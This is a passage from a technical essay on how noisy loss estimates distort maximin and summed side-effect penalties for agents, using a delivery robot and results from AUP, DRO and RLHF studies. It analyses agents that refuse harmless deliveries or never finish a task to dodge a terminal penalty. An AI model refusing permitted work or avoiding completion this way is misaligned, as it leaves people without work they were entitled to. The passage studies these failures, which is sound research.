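| 1,000 | 74% | 46% | 0.6% | 47% |

As the crowd grows, nearly all mistakes under maximin become refusals to deliver. Under the total, the rates of both kinds of mistake approach 50%, because the noise in the sum becomes much larger than either the delivery's value or the one person's loss. With a hundred people nearby, the robot delivers despite a loss of 5 about 42% of the time under the total and 2% of the time under maximin. If the designer uses the average, the robot delivers almost every time in both situations, as it would with perfect information.

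Under maximin, the robot refuses more often when everybody loses a little. If each person on the main street loses 0.5, the delivery is still worthwhile by the maximin standard, however many people there are, but the robot refuses it 6% of the time with ten people, 46% with a hundred and almost always with a thousand. Having several routes helps, because the robot stays put only if it rejects all of them. With a thousand people and independent errors, it stays put 22% of the time when there are five harmless routes, compared with 74% when there is one.

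The bias can also build up during a task. An agent that compares each action with the no-op, as in the scheme of Tong and colleagues, incurs a new penalty at every step. One step changes little, so its σ is probably small. But even with σ = 0.2 per step and only ten people, 20 harmless steps add an average of 6.2 to the penalty, about twice the value of the delivery, whereas standing still for 20 steps adds nothing.

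An agent that is penalized only at the end can also avoid the penalty by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues note that their agent may avoid terminal states to escape a bad value for others. They prove that this can't happen if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and the agent has some policy that is sure to finish. It can happen with discounting. If each step has a reward of -1 and the discount factor is 0.9, walking around forever gives a total of -10. Finishing immediately gives -1 minus 0.9 times the final penalty, so the agent never finishes if it expects a penalty above 10. Overestimating the worst loss therefore makes the agent more likely to never finish.

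### The case for caution

Turner and colleagues defend cautious agents by pointing to irreversible harm. Designers who notice a mistake can correct the reward function, but that doesn't repair broken equipment or heal an injured worker. Refusing a delivery usually causes only a delay, so it makes sense to accept many unnecessary refusals to prevent one injury.

Some decision theorists also defend caution on grounds of ignorance. In the maxmin expected utility model, which Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1989, a person who can't settle on one probability distribution considers a set of them and judges each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, explain that a larger set can reflect less information or a stronger dislike of ambiguity, and that it leads to more cautious choices. By this reasoning,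 a robot that knows little about the people around it should hesitate more.

Taking the maximum of noisy estimates makes the robot hesitate more when those estimates are less certain, because the bias is proportional to σ. But the bias also depends on the number of bystanders, and it doesn't depend on how bad or permanent the harm could be. With the same σ, a harmless action near ten people gets a margin of 1.54 whether the possible harm is a short delay or a broken leg.

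The margin is also smallest where it is most needed, averaging only 0.01 in the alley, where one resident loses 4. A robot choosing between the alley and staying put still takes the alley 16% of the time. So I would not count the bias as a safety feature, even for a designer who wants a cautious robot.

A designer could try to reduce the refusals by starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does useful work, as Turner and colleagues suggest. But with a noisy maximum, lowering the weight also removes protection. To refuse no more than 5% of harmless deliveries near a thousand people, the robot needs a weight of about 0.77. At that weight it would choose the alley over staying put 43% of the time, compared with 4% at a weight of 1.

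### Noisy values in attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes an agent for changing its own ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. For action a in state s, the penalty is

Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

where Q_i is the learned value of an action for goal i, and ∅ is the no-op. If the agent chooses the no-op, the two terms are the same number and cancel exactly, however wrong that number is. Any other action gets the average penalty of 0.80σ per goal that absolute differences produce even when nothing changes. AUP is therefore biased toward the no-op too, although it adds the changes instead of taking the largest. If the designer averages over the goals, the bias stays at 0.80σ however many there are.

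In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game in which an agent earns reward for building or removing some patterns of cells and can damage others by accident. With one auxiliary goal and the default penalty weight of 0.1, the agent earned 98% as much reward as an agent without a penalty and caused just over half as many side effects. At a weight of 0.5 it became more conservative, and at higher weights it stopped moving. This resembles the over-caution in the calculations above, but a higher weight magnifies the penalty for real changes as well as for noise, so the result doesn't show that noise was responsible.

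Other results from Turner and colleagues suggest that poor estimates can also make an agent less careful. Auxiliary goals based on more complex descriptions of the game were harder to learn, and agents that used them generally caused more side effects. When they used the simplest description and trained agents on more levels, reward fell. They speculate that the auxiliary goal became noisier and the penalty less meaningful. A badly learned penalty may have little to do with the damage an action causes, in which case the agent has no reason to avoid that damage.

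None of this isolates the effect of noise. Turner and colleagues did not add errors on purpose, and the experiments in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* used a perfect model of the environment to predict the result of the no-op. Alamdari and colleagues compared several rules in their doll grid but reported no test with noise in the value functions. That grid would suit such a test, because the rules already lead to different choices there without noise. An experimenter could add errors of a known size to each agent's value function and count how often they change where the doll ends up under each rule.

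### Why the worst-off bystander keeps changing

Because only the largest estimate sets a maximin penalty, the value of protecting one person depends on the estimates for others.

For example, suppose the robot estimates a loss of 2.9 for Ann, 3.0 for Bob and nothing for eight other residents. A detour that spares Bob lowers the maximin penalty by 0.1. If the robot then revises Ann's loss to 3.1, the same detour no longer lowers the penalty, although Bob's estimated loss has not changed. If the detour reduces the robot's task reward by 0.05, the robot takes it before the revision but not after. The detour lowers the average loss by 0.3 in both cases.

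Such switches are most common when people lose about the same amount. If all the losses are equal and the robot makes entirely new estimates, a different resident has the largest estimated loss 90% of the time with ten people and 99% with a hundred. Smaller revisions cause fewer switches. With two people and a correlation of 0.9 between the old and new errors, the order changes 14% of the time. The average gap between the top two estimates shrinks from 0.54σ with ten people to 0.36σ with a hundred, so in larger crowds a smaller revision is enough to change which resident has the largest estimated loss.

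A change in which person counts doesn't always change the chosen action, and a summed penalty can also lead to unstable choices. If an agent picks the better of two actions with probability p and then chooses again with independent errors, it switches actions with probability 2p(1 − p). The next table applies this formula to the earlier comparison of two actions that affect the same people, where the worse action causes some extra harm.

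| Extra harm from the worse action | People | Average reverses | Maximin reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to everybody | 10 | 23% | 39% |
| 3 to one person | 10 | 38% | 15% |
| 0.5 to everybody | 100 | under 0.1% | 32% |
| 3 to one person | 100 | 49% | 32% |

Maximin is less stable than the average when the actions differ a little for everybody, but more stable when they differ a lot for one person. In the second case, with a hundred people, the average's choice is close to random.

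### Repeated planning

A robot on a street replans every few seconds. If each plan uses fresh estimates, the robot may switch back and forth between routes or repeatedly stop and start. With a hundred people on the main street, each losing 0.5, the robot refuses the delivery 46% of the time, so two successive plans disagree about half the time. A robot that keeps stopping in the middle of a sidewalk obstructs people, but the stepwise baseline gives each stop a penalty of zero.

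Replanning can also undo the caution described above. Suppose the robot waits whenever it rejects a delivery, tries again with fresh estimates, and leaves as soon as one plan looks good. Near a thousand people who would lose nothing, it leaves within ten tries 95% of the time, so over-caution mostly just delays it. But retrying also makes it more likely to take the alley. With ten residents, a single plan favors the alley over staying put 16% of the time, but at least one of ten plans does 82% of the time. The optimizer's curse applies here to repeated estimates of one action instead of single estimates of many actions.

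These figures assume that each plan has new, independent errors. If the robot keeps using the same wrong estimate, its decision won't change, and retrying won't help or hurt. A real robot would probably fall between these two cases, because new camera images change some of its estimates but not its model of what people value.

### Gradient training

When a designer trains a policy by gradient descent, each update changes the policy slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty fastest. If the penalty is the average of people's estimated losses, everyone's estimate affects that direction, and independent errors partly cancel. If the penalty is the maximum, only the person with the largest estimate affects the direction, so adding more people doesn't reduce the noise in the update.

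Suppose a robot's path runs between two residents, and x is its distance from the middle. One resident loses 1 + x and the other 1 − x, so the larger loss is smallest at x = 0. Even without noise, updates of a fixed size eventually overshoot the middle and then move the path back and forth across it. With σ = 1, an update moves the path in the right direction 92% of the time at x = 1, where one resident clearly loses more, but only 56% of the time at x = 0.1. The policy therefore gets close to the middle fairly reliably but keeps moving around it unless the designer shrinks the updates during training.

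### Worst-group training

Machine learning researchers have measured this kind of instability in worst-group training, where a model learns mainly from the data on which it seems to do worst. The trainer has to estimate which data that is, so noise can misdirect training just as it misdirects a maximin penalty. These experiments offer no evidence on over-caution, because a model in training has no option like staying put. Trainers can also remeasure losses at every step, whereas a robot may never find out what a resident lost.

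In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to imitate three expert models, one each for math, code and following instructions. They began with a standard form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a model for the least favorable mix of data within some range. At each step, it multiplies the weight of subject d by exp(η · ℓ̂_d) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. ℓ̂_d is the loss on subject d, estimated from a limited number of the model's answers, and η controls how fast the weights change.

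The subject with the highest estimated loss changed 52 times in 145 steps. Excluding sudden spikes, the gap between the top two subjects was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise on 54% of steps. Some of the changes may have been real, since training changes the true losses, but many were probably due to noise.

The weights also accumulate errors, because each one depends on all previous estimates. If two subjects have the same true loss and each estimate has independent noise with standard deviation ν, the logarithm of the ratio of their weights has a standard deviation of ην√(2s) after s steps. For example, if ην = 0.05, a difference of one standard deviation after 145 steps gives one subject 2.3 times the weight of the other. This accumulation would affect a robot trained with such weights, but not one that calculates a new maximum for each plan.

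Identifying the worst-off group can take a lot of data when the groups are close. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, derive an amount of data that is enough to find that group and train for it. When finding the group accounts for most of this amount, the total grows with 1/Δ⁴, where Δ measures the gap between the worst-off group and the next, so halving the gap multiplies it by 16. This is an upper limit, and less data may be enough. With independent normal estimates, telling two bystanders apart with the same reliability takes four times as much data when the gap between their losses halves.

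### Spikes, outliers and different scales

In the run Chen and colleagues describe, the measured loss for code rose to about 30 times its usual level within a dozen steps. The weight on code rose from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high until training ended, even though code was no longer the worst subject. Under this update rule, a single extreme reading permanently shifts the weights in proportion to its size.

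In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) had already traced similar instability to outliers. They tested two worst-case methods on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. One method minimized the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a set fraction of examples with the highest losses. On the original data, both methods were less accurate than ordinary training, on average and for the worst-performing of four demographic groups. Their accuracy also fluctuated during training while the training loss fell steadily, which suggests that the optimization itself was working.

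Zhai and colleagues then removed the 200 examples that an ordinary model fitted worst, retrained it, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, the worst-case methods became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the labels in this cleaned dataset, ordinary training did only slightly worse, but the worst-case methods again became much less accurate and stable. The flipped labels are the stronger evidence because they were known to be wrong. Some of the removed examples may have been correct but difficult, the kind that worst-case training is supposed to help with.

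They also tested a trimmed version, which leaves out the highest losses. The table shows accuracy on the worst group for COMPAS and two larger datasets, one of celebrity photographs and one of online comments.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

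On CelebA, CVaR helped the worst group considerably but was unstable. Its average accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points across passes through the data, compared with 0.7 for ordinary training. The table understates how much this instability can hurt, because Zhai and colleagues kept the version of each model that did best for the worst group on separate validation data. A designer who can't check the results for each group might keep a much worse version. A robot's designer would often be unable to check, for lack of any record of what bystanders lost.

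Chen and colleagues also found a problem unrelated to random noise. Losses measured against different experts had different natural scales. When the scheduler used the raw losses, it eventually gave all the training to code, while instruction following, which had slipped furthest from its own best level, got almost none. A robot would make the equivalent mistake if it protected whoever had the largest raw loss figure instead of whoever was losing most.

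The revised scheduler responds less to differences within the noise, limits the influence of spikes and measures each subject's decline from its own best level. It came first on five of six benchmarks, including 2024 AIME math problems, where it scored 26.7% compared with 23.9% for standard DRO. Part of the difference may have another cause, because standard DRO reweighted each subject's loss while the revised scheduler changed how many questions the model saw. Even standard DRO beat a fixed mix of subjects on all six benchmarks, so responding to a noisy worst case was still better than ignoring it.

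Chen and colleagues also added noise deliberately by corrupting the code expert's predictions from step 30, which raised the measured loss for code about 2.5-fold. A competing scheduler that rewards fast progress cut code's share of the questions to 18% and moved nearly all of the difference to math. The revised scheduler kept code at about 33%, close to its share without the corruption. The test did not include standard DRO, but its update rule would have moved weight toward code.

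### Groups with little data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, learns a separate reward model for each group of people, then trains the language model to help the group with the lowest reward. Mukherjee and colleagues tested it on movie reviews, with a majority that preferred positive reviews and a minority that preferred short ones. The minority's results got worse as its share of the data shrank, and it needed about 20% of the data to do nearly as well as the majority.

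A second test shows how much of the problem comes from estimation. The majority now wanted short reviews, and the minority wanted short, positive ones. Under MaxMin-RLHF, which used estimated rewards, the minority's average score was 0.59 when it supplied 1% of the data and 0.67 when it supplied 20%. When Mukherjee and colleagues used the true rewards with the same maximin objective, the score was 0.81. The majority scored between 0.45 and 0.59 with estimated rewards and 0.85 with true ones. Estimation errors can therefore make a maximin policy worse for everyone, not just the worst off.

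The proposed alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, uses the combined data to learn features that all the groups share, then estimates how much weight each group puts on them. The next table shows how often the minority preferred each method's answers to those of a model trained on the true rewards. In the math task, the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted detailed ones.

| Minority's share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Math, MaxMin | Math, SharedRep |
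|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 25% | 20% | 30% |
| 5% | 25% | 26% | 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 28% | 32% | 11% | 29% |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 31% | 25% |
| 20% | 24% | 31% | 32% | 23% |

Pooling raised the minority's win rate by up to 20 percentage points, with the largest gain in the math task at a 5% minority share. But at shares of 15% and 20%, MaxMin-RLHF did better on math. Its math results rise and fall irregularly as the share grows, so some of the differences may come from chance variation between training runs.

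A robot could pool data in the same way. If it had never seen a particular resident use the ramp, it could still learn from other people how much a detour burdens someone in a wheelchair. This would make its estimate for that resident less noisy, but more of its errors would be shared across wheelchair users.

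## Corrections that reduce the error before or during aggregation

Pooling data across people, as SharedRep-RLHF does, improves the estimates an agent starts with. A designer can also adjust the finished estimates, change how the agent combines them, or collect more data on the people whose estimates affect the penalty most.

### Shrinking noisy estimates

Shrinkage moves each estimated loss toward a typical loss, and it moves the noisiest estimates furthest. Suppose true losses vary across bystanders with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate for bystander i has a standard error of s_i. If both the losses and the errors are normal, the best guess for that person's loss is

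new estimate = m + λ_i(L̂_i − m), where λ_i = τ²/(τ² + s_i²)

An exact estimate has λ_i = 1 and does not change. If an estimate's noise is much larger than the spread of true losses, λ_i is close to 0 and the agent uses a value close to m.

For example, suppose m = 2 and τ = 2. Resident A has an estimated loss of 6 with a standard error of 4, and resident B has an estimated loss of 4 with a standard error of 1. Then λ is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2 for A and 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 for B. A's estimate falls to 2.8 and B's to 3.6, so B replaces A as the worst-off person and the maximin penalty falls from 6 to 3.6.

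*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) shows the same effect in real data, using estimates of toxoplasmosis infection rates in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate was 29% above the expected level, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. Shrinkage reduced its estimate to 3.5% above and moved it to twelfth place. The city with the second-highest rate, at 21% above with a standard error of 4 points, fell only to 19% and moved into first place.

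When all the estimates are equally noisy, λ is the same for everyone and the order of the estimates doesn't change. Shrinkage then affects only the size of the maximin penalty relative to the task reward and the penalties for other actions. A summed penalty doesn't change if the agent uses the average of the same estimates as m, because the upward and downward adjustments cancel. To make the sum less noisy, a designer would have to shrink the estimates toward losses measured elsewhere, such as on other streets.

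### Why shrinkage answers the optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler proposed this remedy themselves, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post, quotes their argument at length. An ordinary unbiased estimate is right on average when the true loss is fixed and the errors vary, whereas a shrunk estimate is right on average over all the true losses that could have produced the agent's data. The agent uses those data to pick an action or a worst-off person, so the shrunk estimate is still right on average after the pick.

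Suppose the true losses of ten residents vary around m with τ = 1, and the estimates have σ = 1. The largest estimate averages m + 2.18, but the true loss of the resident it belongs to averages only m + 1.09. Here λ is 0.5, so shrinkage lowers the average of the largest estimate to m + 1.09.

The resident who really loses most loses m + 1.54 on average, so the shrunk maximum is 0.45 too low as an estimate of the worst loss. The agent has computed the highest of the residents' expected losses, which is lower than the expected value of the highest loss. For residents A and B, the first is 3.6 and the second is 4.1. B has the higher expected loss, but A is more likely to have lost more than 5 (11% compared with 6%), because the agent knows so little about A.

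This assumes that the agent knows m and τ. If it doesn't, it can estimate them from the data. A commenter on the same post describes ten boxes of coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One is labeled 50 and holds exactly 50. The other nine each hold 45, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest label is 60. The variance of the nine labels is 71.5, and the dice account for 66.5 of it. That leaves about 5 for τ² and makes λ about 0.07. The 60 shrinks to 49.4, so the box with 50 coins narrowly ranks first. With so few estimates, the ranking could easily have gone the other way. Berman and colleagues also warn that the estimated spread is noisy when there are few options.

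### How shrinkage can hide a severe loss

Shrinkage reduces the total squared error over everybody, which doesn't guarantee a better estimate for any particular person. Efron and Morris predicted the batting averages of 18 baseball players for the rest of the 1970 season from their first 45 times at bat. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01. But it predicted only .290 for Clemente, an exceptionally good player who had started with an average of .400 and went on to hit .346.

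According to Efron and Morris, shrinkage can multiply the expected squared error for one member of a group of k by as much as k/4, which is 25 for a hundred bystanders.

Suppose that, in the delivery robot's alley, the estimate for the resident who needs the ramp is exactly right, at 4, and the robot calculates m and τ from the estimates for everybody nearby. With nine unharmed residents, λ is typically about 0.62 and the estimate shrinks to 2.6, which is less than the delivery is worth. With 99 unharmed people, λ is about 0.14 and it shrinks to 0.6. Each additional unharmed person makes a severe loss look more like noise, so the maximin penalty ends up with the same main weakness as the sum.

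Limited-translation estimators reduce this problem by capping how far shrinkage can move an estimate. In the baseball example, Efron and Morris set the cap at 0.68 standard errors, which changed the prediction for Clemente from .290 to .351. The cap reduced the largest possible expected squared error for a single player from 4.60 times the unshrunk level to 1.52 times, and kept 80% of the overall savings. *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators* (Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester, 2009) extends the method to several measurements per person. With a cap, the expected squared error for one person levels off as that person's distance from the average increases, whereas under ordinary shrinkage it keeps growing with the square of that distance.

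But a cap also limits the correction of estimates that are extreme by chance. Another player, Munson, started at .178 and then hit .316. Ordinary shrinkage predicted .244, and the capped version only .218. Munson corresponds to a bystander whose loss the agent has badly underestimated. A designer who cares most about missed harm could cap only downward corrections to the estimated losses, although this would bias a summed penalty upward.

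The next table shows typical results for a hundred people with σ = 1. The values are illustrative. The last row replaces the normal prior with one in which 99% of people lose nothing and 1% lose 4.

| Method | Largest estimate when nobody is harmed | Estimate of 4 for the one person harmed |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Shrinkage with a normal prior | near 0 | 0.6 |
| Limited translation, cap of 0.68 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
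| Shrinkage with the two-type prior | 0.3 | 3.9 |

Limited translation keeps most of the protection and most of the over-caution. The two-type prior does much better on both counts because it allows for actions that leave nearly everyone unaffected but badly hurt one person. A normal prior with a small spread practically rules such actions out.

However, the result depends on how common severe losses are, which designers rarely know. If they assumed that one person in 10,000 loses 4, instead of one in 100, the same estimate of 4 would shrink to 0.9. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, a post about choosing charities, calls the curse extremely concerning where uncertainty is substantial and poorly understood. Rare severe losses fit that description, since an agent may have seen hardly any.

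Shrinkage is also usually strongest for the people with the least data. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, study a related method for training data that underrepresent a group. For example, a minority might make up 10% of the data for a health model but 30% of the patients. Giving the minority its full 30% weight is right with unlimited data, but with limited data it makes the model noisier. They show that a weight between 10% and 30% works better, and that it should be closer to 10% when the minority sample is small. Their goal is the lowest average error across all patients, so a maximin designer couldn't justify the lower weight in the same way.

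### Picking with one set of data and valuing with another

The largest estimate is biased because the same errors affect both who looks worst off and how large that person's loss appears. A designer can separate the two by using half of the data to pick the person with the largest estimated loss and the other half to estimate that person's loss.

van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that this never overstates the true maximum on average. The second half played no part in the pick, so its estimate for the chosen person is unbiased. The chosen person's true loss is at most the largest true loss, and it is smaller whenever the first half picks the wrong person. The split estimate is therefore too low on average unless the first half always picks somebody who really does lose most. If everybody loses the same amount, any pick is correct and the bias is zero.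 This is the case where the ordinary maximum does worst.

For the robot, suppose all the data give a standard error of 1 per resident, so each half gives 1.41. On the main street, where everybody loses 0.5, the ordinary maximum averages 2.04 and the split estimate averages 0.5. In the alley, the first half picks the resident who needs the ramp only 88% of the time, so the split estimate averages 3.5 instead of the correct 4, while the ordinary maximum averages almost exactly 4. Van Hasselt proves that splitting can produce a larger bias than the one it is meant to remove.

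The split brings the average estimated gap between the two routes closer to its true value of 3.5. The average estimate is about 2 with the ordinary maximum and 3 with the split. But the robot correctly prefers the main street less often with the split, 89% of the time compared with 96% without it, because each estimated loss comes from only half the data.

A designer can recover some precision by swapping the halves and averaging the two results, which is called cross-fitting. On the main street, this reduces the standard error of the split estimate from 1.41 to 1.12, still about twice the ordinary maximum's 0.59. The designer can also split the data unevenly. According to van Hasselt, using more of the data to pick the person reduces the bias but increases the variance, and using more of it to estimate that person's loss does the opposite.

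Van Hasselt also gives an example of researchers misreading these errors. Varma and Simon tuned a classifier on an artificial problem where the true error rate was 50%. The best setting appeared to have an error rate of 41.7%, while a split estimate gave 54.2%. They attributed the extra 4.2 points to the smaller training sets, but van Hasselt attributes them to the downward bias of split estimates, which makes performance look worse than it is.

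Resampling can reduce the bias without splitting the data. A bootstrap correction draws new samples from the existing data, measures how much the maximum rises on average, and subtracts that amount from the original estimate. If ten people lose the same amount, each resampled estimate contains the original error plus a new one of the same size. The average error in the maximum rises from 1.54σ to 1.54σ√2, or 2.18σ. Subtracting the difference of 0.64σ leaves a bias of 0.90σ. Berman and colleagues tested versions designed to handle ties better, but the results depended heavily on the settings used.

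In one set of tests, cross-fitting had the least bias when the options were equally good, and the uncorrected estimate did best when the options differed a lot. In a simulation based on real product tests from the company Optimizely, cross-fitting had the least bias, shrinkage had the lowest squared error, and the uncorrected estimate had the lowest regret.

Van Hasselt introduced the split to reinforcement learning in 2010 with double Q-learning, which keeps two sets of action values, uses one to pick the best action and takes that action's value from the other. Lan and colleagues developed Maxmin Q-learning partly because double Q-learning can underestimate action values too much.

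A small game demonstrates this. Going right ends the game with a reward of 0, and going left leads to eight actions with very noisy rewards. When those rewards averaged slightly more than 0, ordinary Q-learning found the better choice fastest, while double Q-learning settled on the wrong one. When they averaged slightly less than 0, double Q-learning found the better choice fastest.

A robot's overestimates of harm also last longer than its underestimates, because it avoids routes it thinks are harmful and never collects the data that would correct the estimate. When it underestimates the harm on a route, it takes the route and can learn from the result, but the residents suffer the harm.

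### Softer rules than the maximum

A designer can also make the rule less dependent on one estimate. A power mean does this through its parameter p. The designer could also average the k largest losses, which for equally weighted people is the same as the CVaR over the worst k/n of them, or drop the highest estimate and take the largest of the rest.

The table applies these rules to ten invented estimates: 4, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. It then replaces the 4 with 0.5.

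| Rule | With the 4 | With 0.5 instead | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Power mean, p = 2 | 1.55 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Average of the 5 largest | 1.80 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| Average of the 3 largest | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Power mean, p = 10 | 3.18 | 1.60 | 1.58 |
| Largest | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Largest after dropping the highest | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The last column shows how strongly each rule responds to the harm if somebody really lost 4, or how far the error distorts the penalty if the true loss was 0.5.

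Averaging the k largest losses limits the effect of an error of size E in one estimate to at most E/k, but it also divides one person's loss by k. The bias falls more slowly than 1/k. For ten unharmed people and σ = 1, the largest estimate averages 1.54, the average of the three largest 1.07 and the average of the five largest 0.74. Using the average of the three largest instead of the largest alone therefore removes about 30% of the bias and two thirds of the weight on a single victim. In the alley, the true penalty under the top-three rule would be 1.33, so the robot would block the ramp even with perfect information.

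The averages work better when an action hurts several people. Suppose five of the ten residents lose 4 each and the others lose nothing. The average of the five largest estimates is about 4, with a standard error of roughly 0.45, while the largest single estimate averages about 5.2. So a designer choosing k has to guess how many people a harmful action usually affects. Too high a guess dilutes the loss by including unharmed people, while too low a guess leaves more of the upward bias.

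Dropping the highest estimate excludes the only person harmed in the alley. The maximin penalty then averages about 1.5 on both routes, so trimming hides nearly all of the difference between them.

Trimming helped the worst-off groups in the DORO experiments, but each group contained many examples, so the remaining ones still reflected the group's loss after the method removed a few outliers. If a bystander has only one estimate, trimming it removes that person from the comparison. It is safer to trim the readings for each person before comparing people. If the robot has nine readings of one resident's delay and recorded one of them in seconds instead of minutes, the median of the nine is hardly affected. The robot can then take the largest of the medians without leaving anybody out. This fails if the same mistake affects most of the readings, as it would if the error were in the software.

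### Measuring the people who matter to the penalty

More data can reduce the noise without weakening anybody's protection, but the best place to collect it depends on the rule. Cousins gives the example of two groups with utilities of 1 and 10, where the designer wants to know the lower one. Once the estimate for the better-off group is within 9 of the truth, that group can't be the worse off, so nearly all the effort should go to measuring the other group. The same applies to a maximin penalty when one person clearly loses much more than another.

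Cousins also derives an approximate value for one more observation of person i:

value ≈ (w_i · ε_i / 2N_i) · (L̂_i / M̂)^(p−1)  (Equation 17)

Here N_i is the number of observations so far, ε_i is the margin of error, w_i is the person's weight and M̂ is the estimated power mean. The margin is proportional to 1/√N_i, so one more observation reduces it by about ε_i/(2N_i). The remaining factors measure how much the power mean changes when that person's loss changes.

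For an ordinary average, p is 1 and the ratio of losses has no effect. Suppose two residents have estimated losses of 4 and 1, with the same weights, margins and numbers of observations. At p = 1, one more observation is equally valuable for both. At p = 2, it is four times as valuable for the resident with the estimated loss of 4, and at p = 10 it is about 262,000 times as valuable.

Equation 17 can neglect people whose losses seem low only because they were poorly estimated. Cousins's fuller version avoids some of this by using the upper end of each person's range instead of the estimate. If two residents' losses are 4 ± 1 and 1 ± 4, both could be as high as 5, so the ratio is the same for both. The second resident's margin is four times as wide, so that resident is the better one to measure next.

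Cousins calls equal sampling "critically flawed" for these purposes. Suppose the robot in the alley observes each of the ten residents ten times, which gives each resident's estimated loss a standard error of 1. With the same hundred observations, it could instead observe everybody four times and divide the other 60 between the two residents who look worst off. About 93% of the time, the resident who needs the ramp is one of those two, and the standard error of that resident's loss falls to 0.54. Equal sampling would need 340 observations to be as precise.

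The same plan would be a poor choice for a summed penalty because it raises the standard error of the average loss from 0.32 to 0.45 and makes the average about 0.2 too low. This bias arises because the extra observations mostly correct estimates that were too high and leave those that were too low unchanged. Under maximin, that asymmetry causes problems in the remaining 7% of cases, when the initial estimate of loss for the resident who needs the ramp is too low and the plan makes no further observations of that resident.

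Cousins proposes an algorithm for designers who can choose whom to measure. It repeatedly picks the group with the largest expected improvement per unit of cost. The algorithm checks its margins only at sample sizes that grow by a constant factor, because if it checked after every observation, it would eventually stop on a lucky result. It also divides the permitted chance of error among the checks. Cousins calls the rule for valuing an observation heuristic, because nobody can know how new data will change the estimates.

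## Corrections that add deliberate pessimism

A robot often has to choose a route before it can collect more data. Its designer can make it treat poorly known losses as larger than their estimates. Designers usually do this because an unnecessary refusal does less harm than an injury.

Raising the estimates also helps when some options are much better known than others. In the earlier example of one familiar route and nine worse, poorly known ones, a robot that chooses the route with the lowest estimate takes the familiar one 0.6% of the time. If it first adds 1.64 standard errors to every estimate, which puts each one above the true value 95% of the time, it takes the familiar route 73% of the time.

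### A margin on every loss

Cousins defines an upper estimate that adds a margin ε_i to each estimated loss before aggregating:

upper estimate = M(min(r, L̂₁ + ε₁), …, min(r, L̂ₙ + εₙ))

Here M is the aggregation rule and r is the largest possible loss, which caps each raised estimate. The designer makes the margins wide enough to hold for every bystander and every option at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. When they hold, nobody's true loss exceeds the raised estimate. The true penalty then can't exceed the upper estimate under any rule that never falls when somebody's loss rises, such as the sum or the maximum. This guarantee covers whichever option the agent picks, so the optimizer's curse doesn't weaken it.

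The guarantee requires wide margins. The robot has 20 estimates, ten for each route. If δ is 5% and the designer divides it equally among them, each margin can fail at most 0.25% of the time, so it must be 2.81 standard errors if the errors are normal. If the designer knows only that losses lie between 0 and 10, and the robot has ten observations of each loss, a more general bound that Cousins lists gives a margin of 5.8.

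Equal margins don't change how the robot ranks its two routes. A margin of 2.81 adds 2.81 to both maximin penalties, 2.81 to both averages and 28.1 to both totals. But staying put still has a penalty of zero. Near ten people, a robot with these margins refuses a single harmless delivery 99.6% of the time under maximin, compared with 1% without them. It refuses 27% of the time under the average and almost always under the total.

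A designer who uses only the maximum needs a smaller margin. The upper estimate of the largest loss is high enough if the margin holds for the person who really loses most. The designer therefore doesn't have to divide δ among the ten residents, and 1.64 standard errors are enough for one route and 1.96 for two. Without any margin, the largest estimate on the main street is too low only if all ten errors are negative, which happens about one time in a thousand. In the alley it is too low about half the time, so the designer needs the margin there.

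With a margin of 1.96, the robot almost never chooses the alley over staying put, compared with 16% of the time without a margin. But it also refuses 80% of harmless deliveries. The margin makes the robot more cautious on every route, including those where using the maximum already made it too cautious.

### When the least-measured person sets the penalty

The margins have a larger effect when they differ between people. Suppose the robot estimates that Carl will lose 1, with a margin of 6, and that Dina will lose 5, with a margin of 1. Adding the margins gives 7 for Carl and 6 for Dina, so Carl's raised estimate determines the maximin penalty, although Dina's estimated loss is five times as large.

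The robot then has no reason to help Dina, because a detour that spares her entirely leaves the maximin penalty at 7. The summed penalty also exaggerates Carl's loss, but it includes Dina's, so the same detour lowers the total from 13 to 7.

Margins make poorly measured people even more likely to look worst off. In the earlier example of ten residents with equal losses, the robot picked the one with the noisiest estimate 31% of the time. If it adds 1.64 standard errors to each estimate, this rises to about 72%.

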